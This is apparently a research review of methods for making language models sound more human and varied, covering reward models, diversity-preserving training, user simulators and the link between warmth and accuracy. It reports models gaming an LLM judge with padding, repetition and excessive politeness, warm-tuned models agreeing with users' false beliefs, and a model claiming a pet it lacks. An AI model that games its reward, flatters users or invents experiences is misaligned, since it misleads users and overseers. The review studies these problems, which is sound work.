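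Reflection put hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations to test whether such a model would switch between two personalities depending on what the prompt looked like. The model's reasoning did not get worse, but models sometimes ignored a small change to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that some features of the agentic teacher were "relatively deeply ingrained". A user who makes a casual request in a technical conversation might therefore get a technical reply. The comparison between the merged model and its teachers includes no conversation score, so we don't know whether merging made its tone worse.

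### Simpler ways to reward a human manner

Some researchers have trained models to sound human without a reward model, defining human-likeness by the examples they chose. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkuş (2025) had Llama 3 70B answer nearly 11,000 questions twice, once instructed to chat like a friend and once to be formal and professional. They then used DPO to train three small models to prefer the friendly answer in every pair.

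In 2,000 public votes on which reply seemed more human, the retrained Llama and Qwen models each beat their originals about 90 per cent of the time, and the Mistral model won 80 per cent. Most voters were high-school students, generally not native English speakers. All three models also got worse at following precise instructions, by 3 to 9 points on the IFEval benchmark, while their other scores changed less. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided preferences can weaken a model's ability to switch styles, which might be part of the reason. But Çalık and Akkuş didn't test whether their models could still write a formal letter.

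A reward for seeming human can also favour the blandest replies. Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, trained a Japanese reward model on people's ratings of 1,600 conversations. The model scores twelve impressions, including humanness, empathy and personality. Its humanness scores correlated with people's at 0.77, compared with 0.32 for a prompted GPT-3.5.

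But the reward model also gave high scores to generic replies like "Yes" and "I think it's good", which sound natural in almost any conversation. The researchers suspect that this is why PPO, one of their two training methods, made a chatbot duller. DPO, the other method, did better, though only one person rated the results for each impression. Because generic replies can sound human, rewarding human-likeness isn't enough by itself to make a chatbot less generic.

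Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, focused on the reward model. Annotators ranked five replies to each role-play message, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rankings. Training only on pairs of replies ranked next to each other failed because the differences were too slight to learn from. Comparing the best and worst replies with the others, or using every possible pair, worked better. The resulting model, RoleRM, agreed with human choices on 88.3 per cent of test pairs, compared with 70.6 per cent for the best existing open model.

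The test suited RoleRM because the same team designed both and used similar criteria for both sets of annotations. The researchers also had a language model rephrase original replies in the test data to keep style differences between sources from influencing the result. That is reasonable for judging storytelling, but it removes much of what separates a human voice from a machine's. They didn't train a chatbot with RoleRM, and given Echo-N1's results, a high test score doesn't guarantee that it would make a good reward.

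In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" as if they had feelings. The original version of each model graded its retrained copy, so no separate judge was needed. The models learned to claim feelings. But when the researchers asked one whether it felt anxious about its existence ending, it began "Yes, I do feel a sense of anxiety about the fact that" and repeated the rest of the question nearly word for word. This is the same formal, explanatory style that assistants use for everything else, so the content of a reply can evidently become more human without its register changing.

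The researchers also trained a version of each model to deny feelings. The versions that claimed feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower than those that denied them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but were slightly more likely to answer correctly in a test that included misleading opinions from the user. Since both versions had been retrained, the comparison doesn't show whether either one did worse than the original model.

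### More variety, or one new persona?

None of these six projects reports how varied its model's replies were after training. Yoshida and colleagues come closest, since they noticed the dull replies and wrote that future work should consider diversity. Reflection made sure the questions in its training data covered many topics and kinds of conversation, but that doesn't show whether the model's replies were varied.

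The design of the rewards gives some reason to expect a single new persona. Suppose a model cancels dinner with a courteous apology 70 per cent of the time, "ugh can't tonight" 20 per cent of the time and "stuck at work, thurs?" 10 per cent of the time. A judge like Echo-N1's labels only the apology as machine-written. Each casual message then becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the apology, according to the formula for the ideal tuned model with $\beta$ at 10. The tuned model writes "ugh can't tonight" about two thirds of the time and "stuck at work, thurs?" about one third. The register changes completely, but the chance that two users get the same text only rises from 54 to 56 per cent.

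That is the favourable case, because both casual messages always pass. A judge that writes out its reasoning may reach different verdicts on the same message. If it passes "ugh can't tonight" 95 per cent of the time and the other message 80 per cent of the time, the first makes up 90 per cent of the replies and the chance that two replies match rises to 82 per cent.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Çalık and Akkuş. One model wrote all their preferred answers from one set of instructions, which asked for everyday words, jokes, personal stories and questions to keep the chat going. One preferred answer describes quantum entanglement as "this crazy cool phenomenon" that will blow your mind. Another gives advice that the model attributes to its grandmother. The retrained Llama model's answer to a question about the meaning of life began with "You know", gave five bulleted headings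 with a short explanation of each, and ended by asking what the user thought. The layout was typical of an assistant, though the tone was chattier. A few examples can't show how uniform the model's replies are, but every training pair pushed it towards the same voice.

Echo-N1 may be less uniform, because its human examples came from many days of real conversation and its empathy judge has to account for who the user is. Two users with different personalities might well get different replies. The same user might not get a different reply on a second try, because nothing in the training rewards that.

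In principle, a judge that detects machine-written text could encourage variety. If the chatbot started half its messages with "ugh", a judge retrained on its latest replies would learn to treat "ugh" as a sign of machine writing and penalise it. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any such retraining during reinforcement learning. Reflection recalibrated its reward model to ratings of Beam's newest replies, so the reward model could learn to penalise a new habit that annoyed people. But its annotators compared replies to one prompt at a time, so they might not object to an opening that becomes annoying only through repetition.

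## Training on real replies and on a range of answers

Echo-N1 and Beam learned from a judge's opinion of their replies. A more direct method is to train a model to predict what a person said next in a recorded conversation. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two approaches on one small tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 short dialogues that people wrote to resemble everyday talk about work, school and leisure.

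The experiment had four conditions. The reward was either a judge's score or the likelihood of the human reply, and the model either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first.

In the judge conditions, the model wrote 16 replies at a time, and a separate copy of Qwen compared each one with the human reply. The copy gave up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including the same information. Gandhi and colleagues also considered rewarding style and intention, but judges couldn't score these reliably, so the reward didn't cover tone. In a check on 50 examples, even Claude Opus 4.5's scores for style and intention correlated with people's at only about 0.35, compared with more than 0.5 for meaning and information.

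Likelihood without thinking is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A chain of thought complicates this, because the dialogue includes what the speaker said but not what they were thinking. The researchers therefore treated the chain of thought as a hidden variable, $z$. The probability of the human reply $y$ after a conversation $x$ is then an average over all the thoughts the model might have:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

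Maximising the left side directly is unstable, so they maximised the right side, which is a lower bound on it. Suppose the model is equally likely to think that a friend will want to reschedule or that the friend will be annoyed. If the real reply has a probability of 0.5 after the first thought and 0.01 after the second, the left side is the log of 0.255, or −1.37, and the right side is −2.65. Training on the right side makes the real reply more probable after whatever thought the model had. It also makes a thought more probable, without using a judge to score it, if it predicted the real reply better than the other thoughts in a batch of 16.

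| Training | Thinks first | Mean log-probability of the human reply | Wins against the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood (SFT) | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, hidden thoughts | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities are presumably averages per token, since −1.24 for a whole reply would mean that the model produced the exact human wording 29 per cent of the time. For the last column, two annotators compared a model's reply with the human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate, so a model that imitated people perfectly would be chosen half the time.

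The judge's scores rose throughout training in both judge conditions, but the models got worse at predicting people and won no comparisons. They wrote long replies, repeated what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and offered several possible lines in brackets. Filtering out the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length only led to new tricks. In one example, the thinking model's reply is full of affirmations and excessive politeness. The judge had no instruction to reward courtesy, so a model can apparently become too polite because politeness raises its score from a judge meant to assess something else.

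A better judge might have helped, since the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was too expensive to use in training. The log-probability test favours the likelihood-trained models because it measures what their training maximised. The human comparisons are therefore better evidence, though they covered only 100 conversations per model. The hidden-thoughts model led fine-tuning by a net five judgments out of 200, which could easily be chance.

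The examples in the paper suggest what the difference might be. When a child complains of feeling ill, the fine-tuned model, speaking as the mother, suggests going to the doctor, as if the child could go alone. The hidden-thoughts model offers to call the doctor and stay at home. To someone whose cat has run away, it replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues consider this empathetic, but the cat's owner might not. The reply is also false, since the model has no cat. A model that learns to predict what people say will also learn to claim experiences it hasn't had.

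### Thinking strengthens whatever training rewards

For the model trained on a judge's score, thinking raised the final score from about 1.4 to about 1.8 out of 2 but made the model far worse at predicting people. Thinking improved those predictions when the reward was likelihood. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought amplifies whatever objective the model learns from. This would help explain the results for reasoning and role-play, where thinking helped some models and hurt others.

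The conclusion rests on two objectives and one small model, and the two likelihood runs also differed in algorithm and learning rate. The drop to −10.2 may also exaggerate the damage. If the researchers measured it after one thought at a time, as in the lower bound, then whenever the model chose a particular reply in its thought, every other reply, including the human one, would have become very improbable.

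The method as they tested it produces a generic speaker. They suggest that the same training on enough of one person's conversations would capture how that person communicates. This would suit a text to Sam better than a general score for human-likeness, but they didn't try it.

### Models that play the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to fine-tune Llama base models to write the *user's* messages, given a rough summary of what the user wanted. They wanted to test assistants on realistic simulated users. Researchers usually simulate users by telling an assistant to play the part.

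| Writer of the user's messages | Detector's confidence that a person wrote them | Variety of words in opening messages | Stayed in the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 90.2% | 94.0% | not tested |
| UserLM-8b (trained on users) | 80.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o, told to play a user | 3.3% | 74.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, told to play a user | 0.2% | 81.3% | 63.3% |

The instructions told the assistants not to be verbose, to spread information over several messages and to make occasional typing errors. Measured by the detector, this barely changed how they wrote. In the role test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question. When the other side said it didn't know, GPT-4o tended to answer the question itself. The assistants also rarely ended a conversation.

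Naous and colleagues point out that detectors like this one mainly learn to recognise assistants' writing, so a high score may show only that a text doesn't sound like an assistant. The scores are still useful here because the complaint is about the assistant register. An instruction to write like a person left that register nearly intact, while training on people's messages mostly removed it.

User models trained from base models also did better than those trained from tuned Llama models. Among the tuned ones, the 8-billion-parameter version predicted real users' messages less well than the 1-billion one. The advantage of base models fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding that post-training adds the style. The results are mixed on whether better assistants make worse simulators of users. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of the six tests and worse on the other three.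 *Flipping the Dialogue* says in its abstract that better assistants make worse simulators, but in its discussion claims only that stronger assistants aren't *necessarily* better simulators.

People's messages to ChatGPT also have their own style, and most are hurried requests, so a model that imitates them well may still be bad at writing to Sam.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at the delivery company Meituan, built a user model that reasons before each reply. In *UserLM-R1*, they gave Qwen3 models a profile to play and had them track the character's trust, emotion and patience. They were particularly concerned that simulated users give in too easily. In a test with agents that used tricks such as false urgency, Qwen3-32B had a failure score of 66.4 when it answered at once and 12.3 when it reasoned first. Their trained version scored 4.5. So an assistant's readiness to agree also carries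 over when it plays a person, though reasoning first can reduce it.

UserLM-R1 was trained on generated dialogues and with rewards based on a written set of criteria, so it is closer to Gandhi and colleagues' judge conditions than to training on real replies. It beat every other model in the comparison by a wide margin when single turns were scored for qualities much like those in the rewards. Over whole conversations, it scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (73.5 against 73.6). No human comparison supports the claim that it sounds like a person.

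### A separate weight for variety

Training on real replies can preserve variety as a side effect. UserLM-8b's opening messages, for example, were about as varied in wording as those of real users. Other researchers have tried to preserve variety directly while still training on preferences.

Slocum and colleagues replace the single weight in the KL penalty with two, a method they call soft preference learning. With $a$ for the entropy $H$ and $b$ for closeness to the starting model $\pi_0$, the model maximises

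$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] + a\,H(\pi) + b\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

and the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,b/a}\; e^{\,r(x, y)/a}$$

Ordinary preference tuning is the case where $a$ equals $b$. In the example of the two messages to Sam, 60 per cent of raters prefer the apology, and the starting model writes the two messages equally often. When both weights are 0.1, the tuned model apologises 98 per cent of the time. Raising $a$ to 0.2 lowers this to 88 per cent, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60 per cent, which matches the share of raters who prefer the apology.

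The exponent $b/a$ also evens out the starting model's probabilities. If the model writes one of two equally good replies 90 per cent of the time, setting $a$ to twice $b$ reduces that to 75 per cent. This helps when both replies are good, but it also makes rare bad replies more common, which may be why Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when $a$ was very high. They got the best results from settings between ordinary tuning and full proportionality.

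The effect resembles raising the temperature, but applies to whole replies instead of single tokens. The replies keep the same ranking, so the best one remains the most likely. In one example, Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The model trained with DPO called the doctor Amelia both times. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. The model trained with soft preference learning wrote two readable stories about doctors with different names, although the second included a confusing stray character.

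They tested the method on a Mistral model with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than raising the temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six of them. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it solved 10 per cent more than ordinary DPO, but DPO did better on easier problems. The variety measures covered meaning, logical disagreement and content, so they don't show whether the tone became more varied.

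### Rarer answers as the preferred examples

Another approach changes the pairs of answers the model learns from but keeps the same objective. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model write many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would then contrast the best answer with the worst. This method instead takes a group of answers near the top score and a group near the bottom, and prefers the rarest answer in the top group over the most common in the bottom group. If "stuck at work, thurs?" scored nearly as well as the usual apology, it could become the preferred example because the model seldom wrote it.

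The first task was to generate random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original Llama 3.1 8B named more than a tenth of them Astrid. On average, 24 per cent of the details in its valid answers were distinct. Repeated DPO on the model's own latest answers reduced this to 9 per cent, while the new method instead raised it to 54 per cent with about the same quality score. For GPT-4o, the figure was 1 per cent.

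For the second result, the abstract reports a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity" over DPO, but this figure comes from lists of five keywords for a story. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs, the stories had only 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's keywords, and scored slightly lower for quality. They had 6 per cent more distinct words than stories based on Llama's own keywords. Evidently, much of the variety in a plan is lost when an ordinary tuned model turns it into a story.

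Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, look for rare answers in the base model. They have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, filter out unsafe or unhelpful ones, and build preference pairs that favour answers unlike the rest. This could bring back lost ideas, but the rewriting probably puts them in the assistant register. For example, a tuned model told to improve a base model's "ugh can't" might well turn it into an apology.

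Rewards can also apply to a whole group of answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward quality and variety of meaning together, using a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool that favours sets whose members differ. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model further on creative writing, then rewards groups of stories that vary in genre, style, names and, unusually, tone. The paper reports large gains in variety without a loss of quality. A similar reward for everyday messages would address the complaint about assistants fairly directly if a judge could recognise tone. Gandhi and colleagues' failed attempt to score style gives some reason to doubt that it could.

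### Separating what to say from how to say it

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* argues that a model trained on example answers learns how to respond well, which developers want, but also learns the narrow range of subjects in those examples. The paper's remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the two.

The base model is trained on passages that another model has labelled with short tags, such as the topic, the location and the people involved, so it learns to produce a wide range of tags. Supervised fine-tuning also uses tagged examples, but it trains the model only to write a good answer that fits the tags, not to predict the tags themselves. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags that the user doesn't see, perhaps "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then writes a story to match.

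The table shows how varied the resulting stories were, measured by the average entropy of eight features such as genre, location and the main character's name.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

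The sixfold reduction in collapse reported in the abstract comes from the largest model. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. But the tags have to be present from the start of training. A 1-billion-parameter model that was given the tags only during fine-tuning reached just 7.06, so developers can't use the method to repair an existing model. All three models are also tiny by current standards.

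The method would probably leave the assistant register in place, because it deliberately leaves the model's writing style to fine-tuning. A story set in Baghdad can be as courteous and tidy as one about a girl named Alice in a cottage. Tags could in principle also describe register, with the model choosing "blunt" or "apologetic" before writing to Sam, but the paper doesn't test this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly uses special tokens to specify which kind of answer the model should give.

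### Setting the mix in advance

If developers know what mix of answers they want, they can make it part of the objective. Dierking and colleagues propose doing this for the perspectives in a model's replies. With $p$ for the model's mix of perspectives and $q$ for the target mix, they add a third term to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

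As before, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull towards the starting model. In the same way, a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger pull towards the target. They prove that the best mix is a compromise between the target and what ordinary tuning would produce:

$$p^* \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}^{\,1-w}\; q^{\,w}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta}$$

Suppose ordinary tuning with a $\beta$ of 10 produces 98 per cent apologetic messages and 2 per cent blunt ones, and the developer wants 60 per cent apologetic and 40 per cent blunt. With an $\eta$ of 10, the model apologises about 90 per cent of the time, and with an $\eta$ of 1, about 67 per cent. As long as $\eta$ stays fixed, blunt messages don't disappear, however large $\beta$ becomes. But the third term changes only how often each kind of message appears, so if ordinary tuning had reduced all blunt messages to "ugh can't", every blunt message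 would still be "ugh can't".

In stance-distribution matching, the practical version of the theory, an LLM judge rates where each reply falls between two opposing views. Training then compares the target with the ratings pooled across many prompts, not prompt by prompt as in the theory. Estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many replies, and Dierking and colleagues also think the overall mix matters more in practice. A model could therefore match the target by being blunt about dinners and apologetic about deadlines, while still giving everyone who cancelled a dinner the same text.

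In a preliminary test with two settings, the method moved the mix of answers on one cultural value closer to its target while a reward pushed the model to one side of another value. No one has tried it on tone, where someone would have to decide what share of messages should be blunt.

Skobelev and colleagues use people's own answers as the target and train only with ordinary fine-tuning. Their models needed about 3,000 examples before all of them stayed within 10 per cent of people's typical rate of repeated answers. Training on fewer could move a model further from that rate. One model started close to it, but early in training it repeated itself more than twice as often as people did on one survey, before it recovered.

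This may be the simplest remedy, but it needs many people's answers to the same kind of question, and the tests covered only survey answers and computer programs. A company that wanted its assistant to write varied messages to friends would have to collect unedited examples from many people.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get some variety without any training. In verbalized sampling, the technique that produced five different car jokes, a user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, then picks one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a program draws one at random according to the stated probabilities. This works because the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes, so even a model that always gives the typical response has to vary its answers.

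Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with asking for all the answers a model could give. On simple questions with many possible answers, with up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B covered 93.8 per cent with probabilities and 92.4 per cent without. GPT-4o did worse with probabilities, covering 87.2 per cent compared with 92.8 per cent without.

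Neither version restores all of the base models' variety. When *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* asked tuned Qwen and Llama models for several stories at once and told them to make the stories different, the stories became more varied, but still less so than the base models'. But for a single message to Sam, a list of five drafts may be enough, since the sender needs only one that sounds right.

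### Same openings, same emotional arcs

Most of these methods measure success by distinct words, distances between embeddings or labels such as a character's name. Stories can differ in all of these and still follow the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories and found that the human ones were consistently less alike. The leading commercial models could imitate a human narrative, but their stories varied less than human ones.

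*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether methods that preserve variety also help with such patterns, looking at how a story opens and at its emotional arc, the way its mood rises and falls. Both collapsed even after training with one of these methods. The paper's early diagnosis is that the preference data contain unstated tastes, such as for a certain kind of opening, and that training exploits and amplifies them. A reward for different words doesn't counteract such a taste. Five texts to Sam could give five different excuses and still all begin with an apology and end cheerfully.

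## Whether users are better off with a more human-like model

Many users might still prefer an assistant that apologizes habitually and ends cheerfully, even if a developer could train those habits away. The volunteers in Zhao's politeness experiments usually preferred the models' replies to people's. An assistant mostly answers strangers, and a courteous explanation rarely offends them, whereas a joke or a curt reply pleases some and annoys others. A plain style also helps people remember that they are talking to a machine, while the model that comforted the owner of a runaway cat sounded natural partly because it made up a cat of its own.

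The polite, generic default has drawbacks too. Constant hedging makes a real reservation hard to notice. A tone that works for a question about tax is a poor fit for someone who wants company or role-play. People also use assistants to write messages they send under their own names, and the default tone can make different people's writing more alike.

In those messages, the assistant is writing as the user. When it writes "so sorry" in a text to Sam, the apology is the user's, and the only issue is whether the user would put it that way. An assistant that tells a user "I'm so sorry to hear that" in its own reply claims a feeling it may not have. Most research on human-like tone studies the assistant's own replies, so its findings may not apply to ghostwriting.

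### Do users want less of it?

The main evidence that they do comes from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*. HumT is their score for human-like tone. It uses GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to compare how probable a text $s$ is as something a person said with how probable it is as something that "it" said:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

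"Hello!" gets a positive score because, in GPT-2's training text, people say hello far more often than things do. Computer code gets a negative score. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text. Four students who knew the project labelled samples by hand, and their labels tended to match the scores.

By this measure, people's answers were more human-like than models' answers to the same prompts, as the popular complaint would predict. But when Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets, the replies raters preferred were less human-like on average than the ones they rejected in every dataset.

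The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where preferred replies averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, which would reverse its conclusion. Each score is the logarithm of a ratio, and that ratio was about 4 per cent lower for the preferred replies. Greetings were an exception, since people seemed to prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query", but that difference could be chance. Age, gender, race and familiarity with language models didn't explain people's preferences.

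It's also unclear whether tone drove the choices. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous, and one model replies "No problem, I can help you with that!" while the other starts explaining how. Almost anyone would choose the explanation, whatever they thought of the tone. Replies with low HumT scores also tend to be longer, and Findeis and colleagues found that voters in Chatbot Arena, the source of one of the five datasets, prefer longer replies. Another of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings from an AI model rather than from users.

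The same confusion affects RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. In one of its sets of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A reward model could do well on those problems just by giving lower scores to answers that contain "I".

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of tone more directly. They used DPO to retrain Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the lower HumT score. Annotators then compared the retrained model with the original on 500 prompts where the retrained model's replies were clearly less human-like. They preferred the retrained model on 40 per cent of prompts and the original on 36 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even that small lead may not be due to tone, because the retrained model had also learned from human preferences in general.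 Cheng and colleagues trained another version on random preference pairs, but the annotators didn't compare it with the others. The experiment therefore suggests that people don't need a model to sound human, but provides little evidence that they dislike it when it does.

### Pleasantries or a person's voice?

The annotators' comments help reconcile the finding with the complaint that assistants sound polite and generic. Those who preferred the less human-like replies called them "less wordy" and "more to the point", and were glad that they left out pleasantries and follow-up questions. One objected to the model "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things".

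These people are complaining about the assistant register. HumT scores much of that register as human, because in ordinary text only a person would say "Happy to help!" The score also rises with "I" and with warm words, both of which are common in an assistant's opening lines, which fall within the first 300 characters of a reply. *HUMT DUMT* prints six example pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Four of the rejected replies offer help, ask for clarification or decline to take a view, all typical assistant behaviour. Only the other two sound like a person talking, and one of those answers "how old are you?" with "i am 30 years old".

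HumT therefore combines at least three things: polite stock phrases, claims to have a human life, and the casual voice of a particular person. Someone could dislike the stock phrases and the false claims but still want the casual voice. A message like "ugh sorry sam, leeds auditors STILL here" would presumably score as human too, but the ratings provide very little evidence about such messages.

Some disagreement remains. One annotator liked a less human-like reply for being more "formal and informative", but formality is part of what other users find bland. Other annotators preferred the original model because it was "friendly", "casual" or "engaging". In the Chatbot Arena data, preferred replies were less human-like within every topic, including life advice and creative writing.

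Cheng and colleagues also suggest that human-like replies, whether or not users like them, can lead people to trust a model too much or become attached to it, and can reinforce stereotypes of women as helpful subordinates. HumT scores correlated at 0.87 with a score for social closeness, at 0.47 with one for femininity and at −0.80 with one for high status. But all these scores are computed with GPT-2 from similar phrases ("My friend said" instead of "He said"), so the method produces some of the correlation. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone was harmed.

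### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested one possible harm directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

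The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were, averaged over models and tasks.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (points) |
|---|---|
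| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. That range is well above the average for plain questions and presumably reflects the worst-affected models and conditions.

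Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as before on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were a little shorter, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result.

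The experiment doesn't show that a human-like voice makes models inaccurate. The warm style combined expressions of empathy, words like "we", informal language and validation of what the user said. Validation seems the most likely cause of the extra agreement with false beliefs, since a model trained to affirm people has learned to do something close to that. A friend who answers "mate, it's round" to someone who thinks the Earth is flat is informal and human without validating anything. The cold models dropped the pleasantries, which people had complained about to Cheng and colleagues, with little or no loss of accuracy.

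### Was warmth the cause?

A later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion. The researchers collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on ChatGPT's original replies and the other on warm rewrites. If warmth caused the errors, the models trained on the original replies should not have had them.

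They weren't. The table averages the results on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used: general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine.

| Model | Change after training on original replies (points) | Change after training on warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long chats in the training data and short factual questions in the tests. Warmth can't be the main cause on these three tests, because it added only slightly to the damage in two models and reduced it in the third.

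The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm replies with cold ones but didn't train a model on the original replies. Shi and colleagues did, but they didn't try cold ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison on models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues' models all have 7 or 8 billion and were trained on about ten times as many conversations. Perhaps heavy fine-tuning harms a small model whatever the tone of the replies, while a larger model is harmed mainly by the warmth. Testing this would require training a large model on each of the three kinds of reply.

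The newer study also does not rule out that warmth encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The original Llama model avoided the sycophantic answer only 3.7 per cent of the time on the study's sycophancy test, so warm training could hardly have made it worse.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment is more informative about honesty. They built a smaller training set from tasks like those in the tests and had GPT-4o answer the prompts either warmly throughout or in a tone that varied with the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user was pressing for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With this better-matched data, models trained on the uniformly warm answers lost little or no accuracy on factual questions, but they became less honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score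 fell by 23 points, DeepSeek's by 13 and Qwen's by 9. When trained on the varied answers, Llama lost 8 points and DeepSeek 6, while Qwen gained 20.

It therefore seems that a model can learn to sound warm without forgetting facts, but is then less likely to stick to them. The varied tone isn't a full solution, because Llama still gave the sycophantic answer about 90 per cent of the time, and the uniformly warm models almost always scored better on six measures of empathy.

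A related result casts some doubt on HumT. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth with another score by Cheng and colleagues, which works like HumT but compares phrases like "The friend said" and "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues tested that score on pairs of replies, it agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o. Empathy and warmth aren't identical, and people confirmed that the warm models' replies seemed warmer, so Ibrahim and colleagues' main result stands. Still, a reward built on a score of this kind could easily change a model in ways nobody intended.

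People don't reliably prefer the model that is better for them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study published in *Science* in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. Advice from these models also left people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. A reward model trained on those participants' choices would have learned to reward flattery.

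### What developers intend

Companies have sought much of this warmth. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's aim for its models to have a "warm relationship" with users.

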